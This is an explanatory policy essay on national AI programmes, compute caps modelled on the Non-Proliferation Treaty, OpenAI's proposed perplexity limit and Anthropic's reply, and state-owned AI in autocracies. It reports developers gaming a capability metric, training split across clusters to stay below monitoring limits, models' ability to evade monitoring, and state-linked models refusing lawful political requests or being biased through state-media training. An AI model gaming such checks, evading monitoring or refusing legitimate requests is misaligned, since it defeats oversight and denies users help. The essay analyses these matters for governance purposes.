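Inspectors need to know where AI chips are to detect cheating on an agreement. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He describes a system in which states forbid training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Each state would also let its rivals check that it complies. People could keep using existing models.

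He lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. National programmes could contribute to several of the fifteen.

The spread of AI chips to more countries could make an agreement harder to verify. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the other 200,000 would be twenty times as many as South Korea's government plans to buy. States that expect a ban might also stockpile chips, and few would open their military data centres to foreign inspectors.

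Barnett therefore recommends selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them remote access to large cloud providers instead. After June 2026, few governments with national programmes will find remote access reassuring. But a single state-run data centre is fairly easy to find and inspect. The hundreds of thousands of chips that private companies may install alongside it, or the small shipments that smugglers move through third countries, are a bigger problem for inspectors.

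National programmes also spread know-how. Barnett worries about distributed training, which splits the training of one model among many small clusters that each stay below the monitoring limit. Countries that divide their computing power among several sites for political reasons, as the EU may with its gigafactories, have a legitimate reason to improve these methods. He also notes that so few people can now advance the frontier that a government would find it hard to recruit them into a secret project unnoticed. National programmes exist partly to train more such people, which could make secret recruitment easier.

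Published weights would cause the most trouble for an international agreement. A small cluster can run a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. If one national developer published a model above the cap, a rule against using it would need nearly every country's cooperation.

Barnett also expects political difficulties. He thinks the most plausible route to a cap is an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. If AI development spreads to more countries, more governments will have to agree, and countries in neither camp will not simply follow, which is the independence that supporters of national programmes want. Barnett discusses this only briefly and does not estimate how much harder each extra government would make the talks. His argument about hardware and published weights is stronger because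 it rests on how the technology works.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked of whom

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement on a dangerous technology can last even if some capable states stay out. Countries began signing it in 1968, and it took effect in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China already had nuclear weapons by then but joined only in 1992.

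The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. They kept their arsenals, and promised not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they gained the right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Many of them were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally, which probably mattered more to them than the technology.

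A cap on frontier AI would reverse this arrangement by restraining the leaders first. A close copy of the treaty would require South Korea and France to stop training powerful models while American and Chinese developers continued, which would make the concentration of power permanent by law. Belfield's version is milder, because any country that accepted the safeguards could import chips and train models on them.

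India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has survived these four failures, partly because one more small arsenal mainly endangers its owner's neighbours. A cap meant to prevent an AI system that nobody can control would fail if even one country outside it built such a system.

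The record on existing programmes is more encouraging, since some countries that had them still joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sweden had worked towards a bomb for years before it joined in 1970. South Korea ratified in 1975 while running a secret weapons programme, which it dropped under American pressure. South Korea's case fits Barrett's logic well, because the United States could threaten to withhold protection and nuclear supplies that were worth more to Seoul than the bomb.

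### Middle powers as brokers and inspectors

Countries without frontier developers can also make an agreement between the superpowers easier. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that offers about $10 million in grants, suggests that middle powers act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties who verify compliance. It points to Britain's safety institute, which other countries copied, and to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that brought together scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere. The foundation already believes in the work it is funding, but its examples are real.

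By Belfield's 2024 count, ten of the eleven members of the international network of AI safety institutes came from middle powers or the EU. Such institutes could run agreed tests on American and Chinese models and report only whether a model had passed, so neither country would have to show the other how its models work. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, spent years working with Britain on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, which was how to confirm that a warhead has been dismantled without revealing its design.

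Neutral inspectors are useful but not indispensable. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Middle powers have more influence over chips. Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated because a few factories are easier to watch than many, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea host much of what inspectors would need to watch.

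None of these roles requires a national model, and owning one could make them harder to carry out. China would have reason to distrust a Korean inspector whose government was funding a competitor to Alibaba, and American companies would hesitate to give that inspector access to their systems.

A state that could break a cap can demand something in return for staying below it. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this some support. Italy and West Germany, which had growing nuclear industries, pressed for a treaty of limited duration, and the final text set an initial term of 25 years with a review every five years. Similarly, South Korea could offer to stop its frontier project if the leading countries stopped theirs, while Norway has no such project to offer.

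The offer has value only if the programme could plausibly approach the cap, but a programme that capable could also break the cap. A government whose programme trails the leaders has a different reason to support limits. If the leaders stop at a cap, a developer a year behind them can draw closer before the cap restricts it. The government's interest changes once its own developer reaches the cap and is restricted too.

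### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies began to call for limits. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers could not keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards. In November he suggested perplexity as a measure for such limits.

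Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, which pretraining lowers. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke it. In Barrett's terms, Altman and Brockman described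 the benefit of restraint but proposed no reward for joining or penalty for leaving. Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage. Olson expects people to avoid such a disadvantage unless others accept it too.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses everything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker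 model first.

Kaplan argued that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. He said a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

Outside researchers reached similar conclusions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the limit worthwhile but weaker than other proposals, because a very capable model could do without the letter Z and would then score poorly at predicting ordinary text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve 52 percent as fast as the open frontier as a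 whole, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. He doubts anyone can assume the same of closed models, but if it holds for them, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

### Would national programmes be bound?

OpenAI addressed its commitment to every frontier lab, which for now excludes every national developer. A limit near the current frontier would not affect Mistral or SK Telecom until they caught up. Most national model projects adapt somebody else's model, so they could keep improving it through further training without changing the original model's perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it, so a Korean or Arabic developer would need a test that was fair across languages.

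How quickly the followers would reach such a limit depends on how much they copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers rely partly on their own chips, data and researchers and partly on American resources, including smuggled chips and the answers of American models. National developers elsewhere probably rely even more on foreign models and chips, so a slowdown at the frontier would slow many of them too.

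In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. Mistral and Cohere would fall under the second stage if they reached the frontier, but Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN would not be covered until the global stage, which Amodei expects to be difficult. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

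Among governments, Britain has gone furthest in proposing an international agreement. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the compact: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents quickly, independent experts check developers' work, and people who would misuse AI cannot get it. Britain also offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute.

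These aims amount to shared standards and incident reporting, without a cap. They suit the G20, whose members include the United States and China as well as South Korea, Saudi Arabia, France, Japan, India and Canada, all of which back national AI efforts. Having those governments take part is an advantage for an agreement of this kind. It would be harder to get them to accept a cap. South Korea's frontier project starts in March 2027, a few months into the British presidency, and its government would have to consider limits on the capability it had just begun to fund.

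## State-owned AI companies in autocracies

A national AI effort can spread power among states while concentrating it inside one of them. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, is owned by the state and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It could make foreign customers less dependent on American developers while giving him more control over people in Saudi Arabia. Agreements between governments do little to protect Saudi citizens from this, because they restrain what states do to one another.

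### Who controls the companies

In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, which builds data centres and AI services. He also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. MGX has bought a stake in OpenAI. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, belongs to a government research council. The American chipmaker Cerebras, the company Inception42 and a state-founded university developed the Jais family of Arabic models, according to *Jais 3* (2026).

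The Saudi crown prince chairs the Public Investment Fund, HUMAIN's majority owner. Aramco bought the other 49 percent, but the state and the fund hold more than 97 percent of Aramco, so private investors indirectly own only about 1 percent of HUMAIN until it lists its shares.

The Russian state owns half of Sberbank plus one share, enough to outvote all other shareholders. The bank, known as Sber, develops the chatbot GigaChat. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the chatbot's developers, reports that they have published some versions but offer the more advanced ones only through Sber's own services.

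The United States has some leverage over the Gulf companies because they need American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and HUMAIN, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. The publicly known terms are mainly meant to keep the technology away from China. Such terms could in principle protect citizens too, but the United States has used its leverage to influence Gulf rulers' foreign partnerships, not their treatment of dissidents. In Russia, an American ban on all advanced chip sales has not stopped Sber from developing GigaChat.

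### What AI adds to a ruler's power

Mass surveillance used to require many willing people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and far more informers, to watch 16 million people. If 35 million people each sent 50 messages a day, reading them all would take about 300,000 officials, each reading one message every five seconds for eight hours. At 30 tokens a message, a language model would have to process 52.5 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $5,000 at 10 cents per million tokens.

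The ruler would still need people or machines to act on what the model found, and would first need access to the messages, which encryption can prevent. Owning the company that handles the messages makes access easier. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which had sought private information about its critics. Saudi officials had to recruit insiders at Twitter because it was a foreign company, but they could order a state-owned company to hand over the information.

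AI could also replace some of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers need. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi's government announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) on automating all its processes by 2027. Much of this automation will probably just speed up routine work such as issuing permits. Gulf governments also have a reason to keep human officials, because public-sector jobs are one way they share oil income with citizens and maintain their support.

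AI could eventually bring in income that replaces taxes. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) called the danger *The Intelligence Curse*, after the "resource curse" of states that live on oil. If a government collects *T* in taxes and *A* from AI, a strike that stops a share *q* of taxed work costs it

*qT* / (*T* + *A*)

of its revenue. With taxes of 100 and no AI income, a strike by a fifth of the workforce costs the government 20 percent of its revenue. With AI income of 300, it costs 5 percent. The government has less reason to give in, and less reason to pay for the schools and hospitals that keep taxpayers productive.

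The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and stayed one. Oil income seems most dangerous where a ruler already controls it, and a ruler would also control HUMAIN's profits.

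AI could weaken citizens' bargaining power more than oil does, because it could also do their work and so make strikes ineffective. For the Gulf states, which depend largely on oil, the more immediate effect would be to replace oil income as it declines. Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15 percent in 2020 after oil prices fell, and a government that needs taxes may eventually have to bargain with taxpayers. Large AI profits would postpone that bargaining, but no government depends on AI income yet.

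### Unrest and facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI already strengthens an autocracy comes from Chinese police purchases of facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. It matched the contracts with 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 with police and other security agencies.

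Beraja and his colleagues first tested whether unrest led the police to buy more AI. Protest rates differ between places for many reasons, so they compared each prefecture with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They then looked only at unrest that local weather could predict, since thunderstorms affect whether people gather but do not otherwise change police budgets much. The estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

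They also tested whether the technology worked by measuring how much unrest followed weather that favoured it, in prefectures with more and less police AI. Comparing unrest before and after a purchase would have been misleading, because the police buy AI where they expect trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in weather that favoured unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average amount of AI, and by about 0.69 where they had one standard deviation more. The additional AI removed about a quarter of the effect. AI and high-resolution cameras together removed at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by schools, banks and hospitals had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run prefectures having both more technology and fewer protests.

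A year after buying the AI technology, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is evidence that AI can replace some of the staff a ruler needs, although patrol officers are much easier to replace than generals.

Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning its first security contract after local unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the regime and its AI industry can strengthen each other.

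The evidence that AI suppressed unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. The police chose where to install AI, and the main estimate of its effect is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it is stronger after adjusting for population. News reports may miss protests, especially where censors are effective. Beraja and his colleagues deny that AI is the main source of China's political stability or that repression is the main source of its AI industry. Their study covers facial recognition, not language models, and most of the effect came through contracts with firms rather than state ownership. An autocrat who can direct private companies through contracts and regulation may gain little extra control by owning them.

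### What state-linked models refuse to do

China controls language models mainly through regulation. Providers must pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the questions, and the five foreign models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave some false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

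The differences were much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was also the only one released before the regulations took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one model is not enough to prove it, and Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish the cause.

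Refusal rates alone can also be misleading, because they don't show which subjects a model refuses to discuss. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that, on text from Wikipedia, DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent, but DeepSeek's refusals centred on subjects such as free speech in China.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, which changes only the country in each request. The requests were for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in the invented place. Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it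 directed the user to official channels. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, but they refused only 23 percent of those requests.

The Chinese models restricted organising more than opinions, as Chinese social media censors are known to do. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise support for a government and 42 percent of requests to write criticism of one. A ruler who fears crowds has reason to restrict even supportive ones. In Chinese, the gap between China and other countries narrowed, but the models evaded 23 percent of political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English.

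This form of control is harder to notice than deleting posts, because researchers can count deleted posts but only the user sees a refusal. A model can also withhold help with tasks that censors of published text never dealt with, such as drafting a leaflet or planning a meeting.

Russian models show a similar pattern. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. Sber's GigaChat and the privately owned YandexGPT refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. According to *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Sber's image generator, Kandinsky, blocked 49 percent of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while the American Midjourney produced an image for every one. Kandinsky even blocked some prompts that used the Russian propaganda language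 of "liberation".

Western models show such patterns too. Noels and his colleagues found that Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. But Gemini is an American company's product, and users can choose a rival with different filters, while Russians with access only to Sber and Yandex have much less choice.

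A state that controls the press can also influence AI models without regulating their answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Many national models are made in much the same way, so a government that controls its newspapers could get a sympathetic model even if the engineers don't try to bias it.

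### Could a ruler buy the same tools abroad?

Many autocracies import surveillance technology, so a national developer may not add much to their power. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 purchases each, a quarter of them from China. Strong democracies bought more, about 18 each, but only 9 percent came from China.

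Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, while strong democracies were not. The autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years. Their purchases of surveillance AI also coincided with declining democratic institutions, but did not necessarily cause the decline, since a ruler who is weakening the courts may buy surveillance AI as part of the same plan. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so secret sales would be missing.

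Foreign suppliers may impose limits that a domestic company would not. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to improve the code of a social-media monitoring tool and write promotional material for it. The material described sending information on protests abroad to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could discover this because ChatGPT ran on its own servers. It could not have done so with an open-weight model running on the users' own servers, and such a model would be good enough for reading messages.

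A domestic developer adds little to an autocrat's surveillance when Chinese suppliers and open models are available. It adds more to his control of speech, because he can choose which requests its models refuse and make those models the default in schools and ministries. It also provides income and keeps AI available to him if foreign companies cut him off. For people in other countries, the larger danger may be that the developer exports its tools, as Chinese firms did after receiving security contracts.

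A country that builds its national model on a foreign one can import another government's censorship. If the restrictions that Liu and colleagues found are in the weights, they could carry over into national models built on Alibaba's Qwen, but the experiments could not distinguish restrictions in the weights from filters that run alongside them. A government whose model inherited a refusal to discuss protests in Beijing might remove the restriction or adapt it to cover protests in its own capital.

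### What makes a national developer a check

Democracies can abuse state AI too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) treats AI surveillance and predictive policing as authoritarian practices that also occur in democracies. British police use live facial recognition, and the Dutch government once combined citizens' data in a system called SyRI to predict welfare fraud. In 2020, a British appeal court ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. A Dutch court stopped SyRI the same year. South Wales Police later resumed using facial recognition under new rules.

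A national AI developer protects citizens from concentrated power only if someone outside the ruler's control can stop its misuse. Courts can forbid an abusive order and punish whoever gave it. Journalists can expose the order if employees can talk to them without going to prison, and an independent board can refuse it if the government cannot dismiss the directors. These safeguards depend on one another, because a newspaper story changes little if no court will act on it, and a court cannot rule on a programme it does not know about.

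Having several domestic developers makes it more likely that at least one will expose a ruler's illegal request, but also that at least one will agree to it. For example, if a ruler asks every developer to build an illegal system for spying on the opposition, each might have a 10 percent chance of agreeing and, separately, a 30 percent chance of exposing the request.

| Domestic developers | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance that at least one exposes the request |
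|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |

When a country has more AI developers, its ruler can more easily find one willing to do what he asks, but he has more trouble keeping the request secret. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, exposure can stop the project, so competition probably protects citizens. Where the ruler controls the courts and newspapers, exposure does him little harm, and having more possible suppliers helps him. Competition still lets ordinary users choose a model with fewer restrictions, unless the same censor approves every model.

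### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

| Safeguard | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | The king appoints the judges | The Constitutional Court removed a president in April 2025 |
| Press | The state controls the national media | Newspapers report openly on disputes over the AI contest |
| Board | The crown prince chairs HUMAIN | Undecided for any new frontier company |
| Developers | One state company dominates | Several private developers, three still in the contest |

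HUMAIN fails all four tests. In 2023, a Saudi court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over social media posts, and later replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison. An engineer at HUMAIN who discovered a secret surveillance project would take an enormous risk by telling anyone. The company may still give Saudi Arabia more choice in its dealings with Washington, but that independence does not help Saudis who criticize their government.

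Outsiders could improve this a little. A stock-market listing would require HUMAIN to publish more about its business. The United States could add limits on domestic surveillance to its chip licences, though China would then have another reason to offer Saudi Arabia an alternative. Publishing models and training records would let researchers abroad look for censorship without the ruler's permission. The Emirati Jais 3 project has released weights from every stage of training, samples of its data and its training logs. Its safety test treats questions about repression and human rights as controversial and judges the answers from both the government's and the opposition's point of view. But a government could run a different version at home that researchers abroad could not inspect.

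South Korea shows why the design matters in a democracy too. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some soldiers and commanders hesitated or did not carry out all their orders, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. The soldiers' reluctance mattered, as did the lawmakers, the courts and the press. AI systems under the president's sole control would not have hesitated in the same way.

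The national contest poses little danger of this kind, since private firms own the models and their benchmark scores are public. The new frontier project needs more care because the state would become a shareholder in the developer. The government could hold non-voting shares, give directors fixed terms, and require a law before the army or police may use the model. It could also let each team keep a copy of the weights, so no future president could control the country's best model by replacing one board. These rules would be easiest to write before the project starts in March 2027, while the private companies can still refuse to join.
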